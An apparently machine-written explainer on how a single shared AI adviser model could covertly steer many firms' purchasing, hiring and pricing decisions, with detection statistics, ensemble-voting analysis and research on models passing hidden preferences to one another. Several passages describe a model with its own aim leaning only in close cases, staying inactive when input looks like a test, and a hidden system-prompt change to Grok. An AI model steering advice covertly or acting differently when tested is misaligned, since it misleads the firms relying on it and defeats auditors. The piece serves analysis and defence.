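# Safeguards against a single AI model steering many businesses

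## How one model can steer many firms, and how hard that is to see

Firms now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which supplier to buy from, what price to charge, whom to interview and which shares to hold. They used to ask managers, analysts and consultants. An adviser model is a model whose recommendations a firm uses in decisions like these. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so competing firms can easily end up with the same adviser model. If its recommendations are slightly biased toward one supplier, all of those firms are affected at once, and a market can move even though no single firm has done anything unusual.

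Steering means a consistent shift in a model's advice toward an outcome its users did not ask for, whether the shift is deliberate or an accident of training. Random errors that sometimes favor one supplier and sometimes another are not steering.

Monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models so similar that they make similar decisions. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field grows the same plant. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Q&A*, Kathleen Creel, a co-author of a large hiring study discussed later in this section, says the more typical case is different algorithms, built in similar ways from similar data, that reach similar decisions.

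### The running example

Suppose that 100 firms in one market use the same AI model for purchasing advice and follow its recommendations. Each firm makes 200 close choices a year between supplier A and a rival, in which both meet its requirements about equally well and a manager could defend either. An unbiased model would recommend A in 50% of these choices, or 100 times per firm. This model recommends A in 52% of them, or 104 times. Each firm signs four more contracts with A, and across the market A wins 10,400 close contracts instead of 10,000, taking 400 from its rivals.

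People inside a firm are unlikely to notice the steering. Each of the four extra contracts went to a sound supplier, so a review of any one of them would find nothing wrong. The yearly total wouldn't reveal it either, because chance alone moves the total by about seven contracts in either direction (one standard deviation). A neutral adviser would recommend A 104 or more times in roughly three years out of ten.

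How much data would it take? The standard approach compares two groups of decisions, say those made with the suspect adviser and those made without it, and asks whether the share going to A differs. The analyst fixes two error rates in advance. Significance of 5% means that the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty when no shift exists. Power of 80% means that it catches a real shift of the stated size four times in five. The number of decisions needed in each group is then approximately

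n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that belong to those two error rates, p is the ordinary share going to A, and δ is the shift. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.02 this gives 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0004 = 9,800 decisions per group. One firm would need 49 years to make that many. Forty-nine firms make them in one year. A single firm that compares one year's 200 decisions with another year's 200 has about a 7% chance of a positive result, hardly better than the 5% it would get if there were nothing to find.

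Because δ enters as a square, halving the shift quadruples the data:

| Shift in the share going to A | Decisions needed per group | Years of one firm's decisions, per group |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 175 | 0.9 |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 8 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 49 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 196 |
| 0.5 points | 156,800 | 784 |

Anyone who knew that A's proper share was exactly 50% would need only 4,900 decisions and no comparison group. In real purchasing, firms ask for advice because nobody knows the proper share.

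These figures also assume that all decisions are independent, but decisions within one firm are correlated because the same purchasing manager makes them, with the same habits, in the same region. If r is the correlation between decisions in the same firm and m is the number of decisions per firm, the required sample grows by the factor 1 + (m − 1)r. With r at only 0.01 and m at 200, the factor is 2.99, and the requirement rises from 49 firms per group to about 147. The example market has only 100 firms, so one year of its records could not fill even one of the two groups. The correction is largest when the two groups consist of different firms. Analysts therefore have a strong reason to want dates. If they compare the same firms before and after a known date, the firms' lasting habits appear on both sides and largely cancel, and the requirement falls back toward 49.

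### Where the lean could come from

A model's advice can lean one way as a side effect of training, because of a hidden instruction from the provider or an insider, or because the model has an aim of its own. The purchasing records show the same 52% in each case. The public evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

There is plenty of evidence that models acquire preferences as a side effect of training. The measurements closest to supplier choice come from shopping and hotel booking. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers, let the models search the web, and recorded which results they selected. To isolate a preference for particular sites, they compared only items that met the same requirements of the request, and they rotated every list of results so that each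 item appeared once in each position. Every model still favoured some sites and avoided others. For the four most frequent sites in each field, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and site showed a statistically clear preference, with a median of 15 percentage points for the favoured sites and 18 points against the avoided ones. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar general retailer.

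The preference could also outweigh quality. Song and colleagues examined pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the model selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the models chose the worse item 68% of the time at the median. That figure was 2% with the sites reversed and 19% between two neutral sites. Part of the preference was for the site's name itself, since every model in every field selected the same title and text more often under a favoured site's label than under an avoided one. To study how such a preference arises, the researchers trained models on pairs of answers marked better and worse. When one site supplied the better item more often, the models learned to favour that site as a shortcut for quality, so the preference can arise without anyone intending it.

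These preferences are far larger than the two points of the running example. By the formula, one firm could detect a 15-point lean within a year, because it would need fewer than 200 decisions per group. But if the model had the preference from the start, there is no earlier period without it to compare against. A second model may be a poor comparison too, because Song and colleagues found that the models largely agreed on which sites they preferred. The study covered consumer purchases and literature searches, so it is unclear how far its numbers apply to a procurement department with its own price lists and delivery records.

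An earlier experiment with shopping agents found more disagreement between models. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop with eight products per category and had models choose one for a typical customer. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a particular Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. When an AI agent reworded one product's description to appeal to the shopping model, the product's share rose by 2.5 to 6 points on average, depending on the model, although only a quarter of the individual trials showed a significant gain. A supplier could therefore cause a shift as small as the one in the running example without altering the model.

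The evidence on investment is thinner and needs more care. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on shares in 427 large US companies. The study gave each model equal amounts of invented evidence for buying and for selling each share, then asked for a decision ten times. The preference score is the absolute gap between the number of buy and sell decisions, divided by ten. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.96 on energy companies, so it gave the same answer nearly every time for almost every one of them. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48 across sectors. A coin tossed ten times would score about 0.25 on average, which makes the lower figures much less striking. A high score shows that a model has firm preferences about a sector's shares, but not whether it prefers to buy or sell them. The paper does report that most of the models lean toward large companies.

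In *The Analyst in the Prompt (2026)*, DeepSeek-V3.1 read 3,575 company filings while playing various professional roles, and in all but one role it scored energy companies lower than companies in any other sector. Real estate companies scored highest overall. The low energy scores could reflect a bias in the model, or energy companies may have filed gloomier reports. An overview in *Your AI, On a Dial (2026)* lists similar findings, including preferences for particular financial products and choices that change with the order of the options.

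Models also give different companies similar general strategy advice. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) tested leading models on seven standard business dilemmas. Whatever the company's circumstances, the models mostly recommended differentiation over competing on commodity terms, augmenting workers over automating their jobs, and the long term over the short. Levina (2026) reports thousands of simulations and describes the choices as almost uniform. If competitors all get the same fashionable advice on how to differentiate, they will presumably differentiate less than each expects.

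There is less evidence on hidden instructions. A provider can place standing text in front of every user's question, and most users never see it. In May 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that someone had changed this text for its chatbot Grok without authorisation, after Grok had begun to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The incident shows that hidden instructions can steer a deployed system on a political topic. Users noticed within hours because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. A two-point lean towards one of several equally good suppliers would lack that sign, because the replies would still be on topic.

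The nearest commercial case involves an older kind of software, RealPage's program for recommending rents. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff et al., 2025) recounts the allegations that the program, which used competitors' data to advise many large American landlords, let them raise rents in lockstep. Whether this was steering in the sense used here is debatable, since the landlords, though not their tenants, may have been getting what they wanted.

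There is no publicly known case of a model steering the firms it advises toward an aim of its own. This is only weak reassurance, because the calculation above implies that a small shift of this kind would leave no visible trace in any one firm's records, and few people hold the records of many firms. The risk is probably best described as unmeasured. Deliberate steering can also be harder to detect in testing than a training side effect, which matters for every defence. A side effect appears in a test much as it does in use, but a deliberate aim, or a well-written hidden instruction, could stay inactive whenever the model's input looked like a test.

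### Sudden, gradual and conditional shifts

When the lean appears matters almost as much as its size.

A sudden shift happens when a developer updates a model. Allouah and colleagues saw one when Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. Market shares in the mock shop changed substantially, and a preference for products in the bottom row of the page became a preference for the top row. The best-known example outside commerce is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which made the model markedly more flattering. Sudden shifts are the easiest to find because one can compare records from before and after the update.

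If A's share instead rises by half a point a year for four years, it ends at the same 52%, but an analyst who compares each year with the last has to detect a shift of only 0.5 points. That requires 156,800 decisions per group, nearly eight times as many close choices as the whole market makes in a year. Only a comparison with a fixed baseline from several years earlier would reveal the drift, and by then suppliers, prices and staff will have changed too. Song and colleagues suggest that one way such a drift could happen is that models' selections enter later training data and strengthen existing preferences. They have not shown that this happens, but they did find stronger preferences in the newer models of the Qwen and Llama families.

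A conditional shift operates only in certain circumstances, such as one industry, one region or one type of contract. Suppose the adviser is neutral in nine tenths of the close choices and recommends A in 70% of the rest. Each firm faces 20 of the affected choices a year and signs four extra contracts, as before. An analyst who knows which choices are affected needs about 98 decisions per group to detect the shift, which five firms make in a year. An analyst who doesn't know has to average over all close choices and again needs 9,800. Conditional shifts can also arise without malice. Song and colleagues found that missing information in a listing can trigger a model's preconceptions about the site, and that supplying the information weakens the preference.

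### Why firms do not spread out by themselves

It would help if competing firms chose different advisers, but they may not, even when all of them would gain by it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) explain why in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

In one theoretical model of hiring, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining name on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the runner-up from a list whose errors have already affected the first hire. Its own evaluator would have given it an independent ranking of the remaining candidates.

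The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must still be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if neither used it.

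The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather use its own human evaluator. The algorithm is then improved until that firm can expect an equally good hire from either. But a rival using the algorithm is a stronger competitor than one using a human evaluator and leaves worse candidates behind, so the firm could expect a better hire if both firms used humans. The same is true for its rival, so the total quality of their hires would also be higher. If the algorithm improves slightly more, both firms strictly prefer it, but the total is still lower than if both used humans.

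This result applies only partly to suppliers, because it depends on a candidate being able to take only one job, and a supplier with spare capacity can serve both firms. The incentive does carry over. A purchasing manager who compares two advisers asks which is more accurate for the firm and has no reason to consider how the choice affects the diversity of advice in the market. In the running example, a firm that left the shared adviser for a slightly worse one would bear the whole loss of accuracy, and the other 99 firms would still lean toward A.

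Later work gives mixed evidence on the size of the collective loss. Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extended the analysis to markets with many firms and found a stronger effect. When firms judge independently and very large errors are rare enough (roughly speaking), the market hires almost exactly the best applicants, however noisy each firm's judgment is. Under a shared algorithm, the errors never cancel out, though applicants more often get the employer they like best. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) limits how large the loss can be. It shows that when each firm picks its source of advice selfishly, the total value of the hires is always at least half of the best achievable.

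That ceiling depends on the advice ranking any two candidates in the right order at least as often as in the wrong one. Steering breaks this condition, for example when an adviser picks A in 52% of cases where the rival is slightly better. The guarantee weakens gradually for small violations and disappears for unlimited ones. In the running example, the violation is small, and the quality of purchasing falls only slightly because A was nearly as good in every case. The harm is in who receives the 400 contracts, and a measure of average decision quality will barely reflect it.

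Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are less worried about monoculture in general. They reject the claim that it leaves more people without jobs, since the number of jobs stays the same, but they take seriously the objection that it loses information that several different algorithms would have supplied. They also argue that discrimination may be easier to trace and correct when a single algorithm is behind every decision than when there are many. That seems right for anyone who can see all the firms' decisions together, but it doesn't help a firm that sees only its own 200 decisions.

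### Evidence from a real hiring system

Almost nobody sees the decisions of many firms together. An exception is the hiring study that Creel worked on, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The data cover December 2018 to December 2022 and contain about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants play short computer games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and for each position an algorithm turns the results into "recommend" or "do not recommend". On average it marks 41.8% of applications "do not recommend", and employers rarely look at those again.

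The researchers followed individuals across employers and counted how many received no recommendation anywhere. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. For every number of applications, the observed rate was higher than the rate the researchers calculated for positions deciding independently, each at its own usual rejection rate. As a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected by all of four positions and about one in 6,000 by all of ten.

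They then ran the same test on an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The calculation that assumes independent decisions fitted those results well. The contrast is suggestive, but the two sets of data differ in the jobs, the countries and the measure of success (a call back in one, a pass mark in the other), and Bommasani and colleagues make no causal claim. They could not check whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs badly, and the screening algorithms are much simpler than language models.

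Only 42 of the algorithms served more than one employer, and few applicants met the same one twice, so most of the repeated rejection came from different algorithms that drew on the same games, which is monoculture in the looser sense. Across all positions combined, no racial group fell below the four-fifths threshold, an American rule of thumb that flags a group whose selection rate is under 80% of the most selected group's. But Black applicants fell below it in 10.6% of the positions that the researchers could test individually, and about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications went to those positions. An earlier analysis by the company's own researchers had used the combined figures. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told Smith that buyers tend to take the claim at face value when they read that a product has passed an audit.

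### Evidence from a laboratory market

The hiring records show decisions that resemble one another, but not whether people follow biased advice when their own money depends on it. Rebholz and colleagues tested that with 129 participants in groups of three. Each participant played a firm that chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds, and the price fell as the group's total output rose. In theory, selfish players settle at 24.75 units each. If all three cut back to 16.5 units each, they share a monopoly's profit and consumers pay nearly twice as much, 50.50 instead of 25.75.

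One set of groups got no advice. A second got individual advice, which was each player's most profitable reply to the others' last moves. A third got collective advice, which gave all three players the average of those replies. A fourth got individual advice from which the researchers had subtracted 8.25 units, the difference between the competitive and the monopoly quantity. Participants knew whether their advice was individual or shared, but not that some of it was biased.

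By the final round, players with biased advice produced 6.1 units less than players without advice, 5.9 less than players with collective advice and 3.4 less than players with honest individual advice. They also earned more than all three groups, though the difference from players with honest individual advice was less certain (p = 0.086). The players in these groups had not communicated with one another. Participants who had followed biased advice for 25 rounds afterwards rated their trust in the algorithm at 3.23 out of 5, compared with 3.29 for those with honest individual advice, a difference well within chance.

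The experiment is small, with 43 groups across four conditions, and the bias was a third of the competitive quantity, far larger than two points in a hundred. The bias also benefited the people who received it, which gave them little reason to complain. The researchers lacked the funds to test collective advice with the collusive bias, so the experiment does not measure what happens when all competitors knowingly receive the same biased recommendation. Language models are closer to the individual condition anyway, because each firm asks in its own words and gets an answer fitted to its own case, while the same bias underlies all the answers. Participants' choices moved steadily closer to honest advice when it was individual, but not when it was collective.

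### Four points at which to stop it

In the running example, someone could stop the model's lean toward supplier A at four points before it affects the 400 contracts. First, each firm chooses which models to consult, and a rule could require it to consult more than one. Second, when the provider changes the model, it could publish the change and release it to a few customers before the rest. Third, many firms hold records of the advice, and an auditor who combined them could find a shift too small for any one firm to see. Fourth, a purchasing manager at each firm reads the recommendation before a contract goes out and can ask why the model chose supplier A.

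## What several models together can block, and what they miss

A firm worried about a biased adviser model can ask several models instead of one. An ensemble is a group of models that answer the same question, together with a rule for combining their answers. It can catch a mistake that only one of its models makes, but it is much less effective against a mistake that all of them make, and models from different companies share many mistakes. An ensemble's protection against steering has to be calculated separately, because a bias toward one supplier may exist in only one model.

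### From one question to one recommendation

Suppose a purchasing manager has offers from supplier A and a rival. The firm's software writes one question containing the requirements, both offers and the delivery records, and sends it to models from three vendors. Each model answers without seeing the other answers. The software then combines the three answers using a rule the firm chose beforehand.

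A firm that uses a majority vote chooses the supplier that at least two of its three models recommend. Averaging works for numbers. If the models suggest prices of $98, $100 and $105, the firm charges $101. A more cautious firm follows the models only when all three agree and sends every other case to a person.

Any of these rules will limit the damage if one model misreads a delivery record and the other two read it correctly, but if all three misread it, the firm gets a unanimous wrong answer. How often all three are wrong together depends on the error correlation, ρ, which measures how much two models are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones.

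### How many advisers three models are worth

The effective number of advisers is the number of independent advisers that would be as informative as a correlated group. For N advisers it is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each adviser's error has variance σ² and the errors are independent, the average of N answers has variance σ²/N. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by the factor 1 + (N − 1)ρ. Dividing N by that factor gives the number of independent advisers whose average answer would have the same variance. In the running example, the correction for decisions made inside one firm has the same form.

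For three vendors with ρ = 0.4, the effective number is 3 / 1.8, or about 1.7. With ρ = 0.78, it is 3 / 2.56, or about 1.2. Adding vendors soon stops helping. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that a part of the variance proportional to ρ remains no matter how many models are added, so the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. That limit is 2.5 at ρ = 0.4 and about 1.3 at ρ = 0.78.

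Majority votes have a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives it for models whose answers depend on underlying scores that follow a bell curve. If each model is wrong 30% of the time and the scores correlate at 0.4, the majority will be wrong at least about 20% of the time, however many models vote.

### How closely real models' errors match

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the correlation (ρ) between the errors of copies of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copies bet on questions about popular misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Their ρ was 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies did no better. Between four small models from different companies, ρ was 0.40, which would make ten advisers worth about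 2.2 independent ones. Questions about misconceptions probably raise both correlations, since the models learned from the same internet that spreads them.

Begin and colleagues also identified preference training as one cause. Most developers finish a model with this step, which teaches it from pairs of answers marked better and worse. In the open Tulu 3 models, it raised ρ, measured here between copies of the same model, from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. These results show that preference training makes one model's repeated answers more alike, but not how far it makes rival vendors' models alike.

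*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for example whether the second followed from the first. With ρ at 0.39, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent advisers. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of an unclear sentence. However, accounting for how much people disagreed about each pair explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

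A firm may gain very little independence by changing vendors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the errors that the most capable models made when choosing the better of two answers. Those errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different providers and at 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07. By the formula, two advisers with that correlation count as about 1.9 independent ones, more than three leading models at 0.42. But the more varied group did not always produce the most accurate vote, because its members also differed in skill.

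The highest correlations come from forecasting and need the most careful interpretation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The correlation between each pair of models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82. After Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the average was 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively one forecaster with some noise.

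That conclusion is too strong because of how Spiro measures errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, and both models in a pair face the same outcome. If two people independently pick random forecasts, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 25 points, for events that happen half the time, their errors will correlate at 0.8. Real forecasts follow events to some extent, which reduces this effect, but 0.78 is probably still well above the correlation that matters for purchasing advice.

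In an applied case, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found an intermediate correlation of about 0.52 between the outputs of five models classifying software packages. At that correlation, the five models were worth 1.6 independent evaluations. The table applies each measured correlation to a firm with three advisers.

| Source | Models compared | ρ | Worth of three advisers |
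|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Copies of one small model | 0.70 | 1.3 |
| Begin and colleagues | Small models from four companies | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven companies | 0.39 | 1.7 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Leading models from different providers | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | Five models, one task | 0.52 | 1.5 |
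| Spiro | Three vendors' models, forecasting | 0.78 | 1.2 |

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This is a different measure and doesn't fit the formula. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. The models date from 2024 or earlier. If that pattern has continued, today's better models will make more similar mistakes.

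Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With random rankings, the figure would be 0.3%. Some of these shared rejections are legitimate, since good models should all rank weak applicants low.

### Whether a vote beats the best model

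*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in this group of studies. It gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

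Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to the models' shared errors, but part of the reason is that the two weakest models were right less than 60% of the time and their votes counted as much as the best model's. Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This doesn't show that the group knew nearly everything and only needed a better way to combine its answers, because each question had four options, and 15 people guessing at random would include at least one correct guess 98.7% of the time.

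Kohli's panel was about as accurate as its best member on one set of sentences (72.0% against 71.8%) and less accurate on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving more weight to the more accurate models closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one whose models voted independently, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent voters of the same skill would almost never be unanimously wrong. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that shared failure looks exactly like corroboration to a human overseer, and suggests treating unanimous agreement on an unclear or novel question as a possible warning sign.

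### The same problem in ordinary software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority output. Calculations of its reliability assumed that separately written programs would fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases.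 But joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently, and on some inputs eight programs failed together.

Knight and Leveson had suspected this, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. In questionnaires, the students named surprisingly similar parts as difficult. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce such failures.

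In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They accepted 48 programs, written in three languages by models from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

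Voting still reduced errors. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. This result is much better than the Colombian one because each program was already right on nearly every input, so voting rarely mixed poor answers with good ones. Purchasing advice is less precise, and a vague requirement such as "reliable delivery" could lead three models to make the same mistake, just as an ambiguous specification led to shared errors in the programs.

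### One steered model among three

All these studies measure mistakes, so they can mislead a firm that worries about steering. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert. That lowered ρ from 0.60 to 0.44 and raised the effective number from about 1.6 to 2.1 without a loss of accuracy. But if the underlying model leaned toward supplier A, all ten copies could still lean the same way. Protection against steering depends on how many of the models lean and how the voting rule treats them.

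If only one of three models is steered toward A, it decides the majority vote only when the other two split between A and its rival. When the other two agree, their choice wins whatever the steered model recommends. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that if more than half of the models keep the same verdict when the input changes, the result of the vote also stays the same.

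Let s be the share of close choices on which the other two models split, and δ the steered model's lean. If the model leans equally in all cases, the lean in the firm's decisions is

s × δ

In the running example, δ is 2 points. If the other models split half the time, 1 point remains, and A gains 200 contracts across the market instead of 400. If they split a tenth of the time, 0.2 points remain, and A gains 40 contracts.

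Correlation between the other two models reduces how often the steered model can decide the outcome, although it hurts everywhere else. If the other two each recommend A half the time, they split in a share (1 − ρ)/2 of cases, where ρ is now the correlation between their votes. The steered model therefore decides half the cases when the other two are uncorrelated, and few when they nearly always agree. But models that agree that often would also repeat each other's mistakes.

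The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the steered model leans equally in all cases. A slight preference changes a recommendation only where that model was nearly undecided, and the other two models are more likely to split on those cases. Suppose each model scores the two suppliers, the score differences follow a bell curve, and the steered model adds a small constant to A's score. If the other two split on a tenth of all cases, they split on about a third of the cases where the steered model is nearly undecided. The vote then leaves about 0.7 points of lean, or around 135 contracts, instead of 0.2 points.

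A model with a deliberate aim could have more effect. If it could tell which tenth of the cases would divide the other two models, it could lean only in those, as in the earlier example of a conditional shift, and the whole two-point lean would survive the vote. It could do this without seeing the other models' answers, as long as it could judge which cases were close. Something similar could happen by accident, since the study of source preferences found that models rely more on their preconceptions when a listing lacks information.

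Sending disagreements to a person can be less safe than taking a majority vote. Suppose the steered model recommends supplier A and the other two models recommend its rival. A loses under a majority vote, but if the case goes to a manager who picks each supplier half the time, A has an even chance. The table shows the effect of a uniform two-point lean when every pair of models disagrees equally often.

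| Share of cases on which two models split | Lean left by a majority vote | Lean left if a person settles each disagreement evenly | Cases per firm sent to a person each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 points | 0.5 points | 150 |
| 30% | 0.6 points | 0.7 points | 90 |
| 10% | 0.2 points | 0.9 points | 30 |

When models usually agree, a model that dissents alone gains from having the decision referred to a manager. The manager would remove most of that gain by following the majority unless there is a good reason not to.

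If a business averages the prices suggested by three models, one model that goes 2% too high still raises the average by about 0.7%, however closely the other two agree. A single absurd price can move the average a long way. Using the middle of the three prices instead avoids that.

### When the models lean together

This protection fails if all three models lean toward A. If each recommends A in 52% of close choices and their votes are otherwise independent, A wins the vote in 53.0% of those choices (0.52³ + 3 × 0.52² × 0.48). A then gains 600 contracts across the market, 200 more than with a single adviser. Voting strengthens the shared lean because it reduces the random variation in the models' recommendations. If the votes are strongly correlated, the gain falls back toward 400.

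Having the models debate does not solve the problem either. In an experiment by Begin and colleagues, ten copies of a model debated before answering. They were right 74% of the time when one copy had instructions to mislead the others, and 44% of the time when nine did.

Models from different vendors can have the same bias because they were trained on the same data. The study of source preferences showed that models largely favour the same shopping sites. A shared bias can also come from a shared teacher. Developers often train a new model, the student, on text written by an existing model, the teacher, and the student may pick up more than the content of that text.

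*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that began this line of research. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, then trained a student model that started from the same base model on the remaining lists. The student often came to prefer owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

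That paper attributes the effect to the training method its title refers to, which saves compute by adjusting a model through a small set of added weights. Feng and colleagues disagree. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student model named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time under the most restricted form of the method and 3% of the time under full training. With far more data, full training also passed on the preference.

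An ensemble's protection depends largely on whether a preference can pass between different vendors' models. Cloud and colleagues concluded that number lists carry a preference only between models with the same base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the open models OLMo and Qwen. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials for *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* and found some transfer between models of different designs. When teacher and student were the same model, the student ended with a stronger preference than every comparison student in 97% of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. Between models of different designs, this happened in 14% of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

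Tang and colleagues worked mainly with very small models and preferences for animals, and the strongest transfers between different models often followed long training that damaged the student model's language. Their result is therefore weak evidence about commercial advisers. Still, even a gain of 2.5 points, which counts as small in this research, is larger than the lean in the running example.

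Ordinary text seems to carry preferences between models more easily than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe work by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model was told to favour, for instance, the United Kingdom, and then answered everyday requests. A filter removed answers that hinted at the preference, yet students from other model families could still acquire it. Later analysis suggests that the remaining text kept faint traces that a careful reader could often find. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that preferences transfer most consistently within one model but can also pass to others when the requests cover many subjects.

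Filtering training data is a doubtful safeguard against one model passing its preferences to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models acquired a teacher model's preference from accurate paraphrases in which keyword checks found no sign of it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up related traits, so a test for the teacher's exact preference may miss part of what the student learned. These experiments used traits such as favourite animals and colours, and it is unknown how strongly a preference for a supplier would pass from one company's model to another's.

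A firm that wants models without a common source needs to know each model's lineage, meaning its base model, training data and teacher models. The vendor's name is a poor guide to that lineage. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 questions that both missed. They know of no public statement that connects the two models.

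### What an ensemble costs

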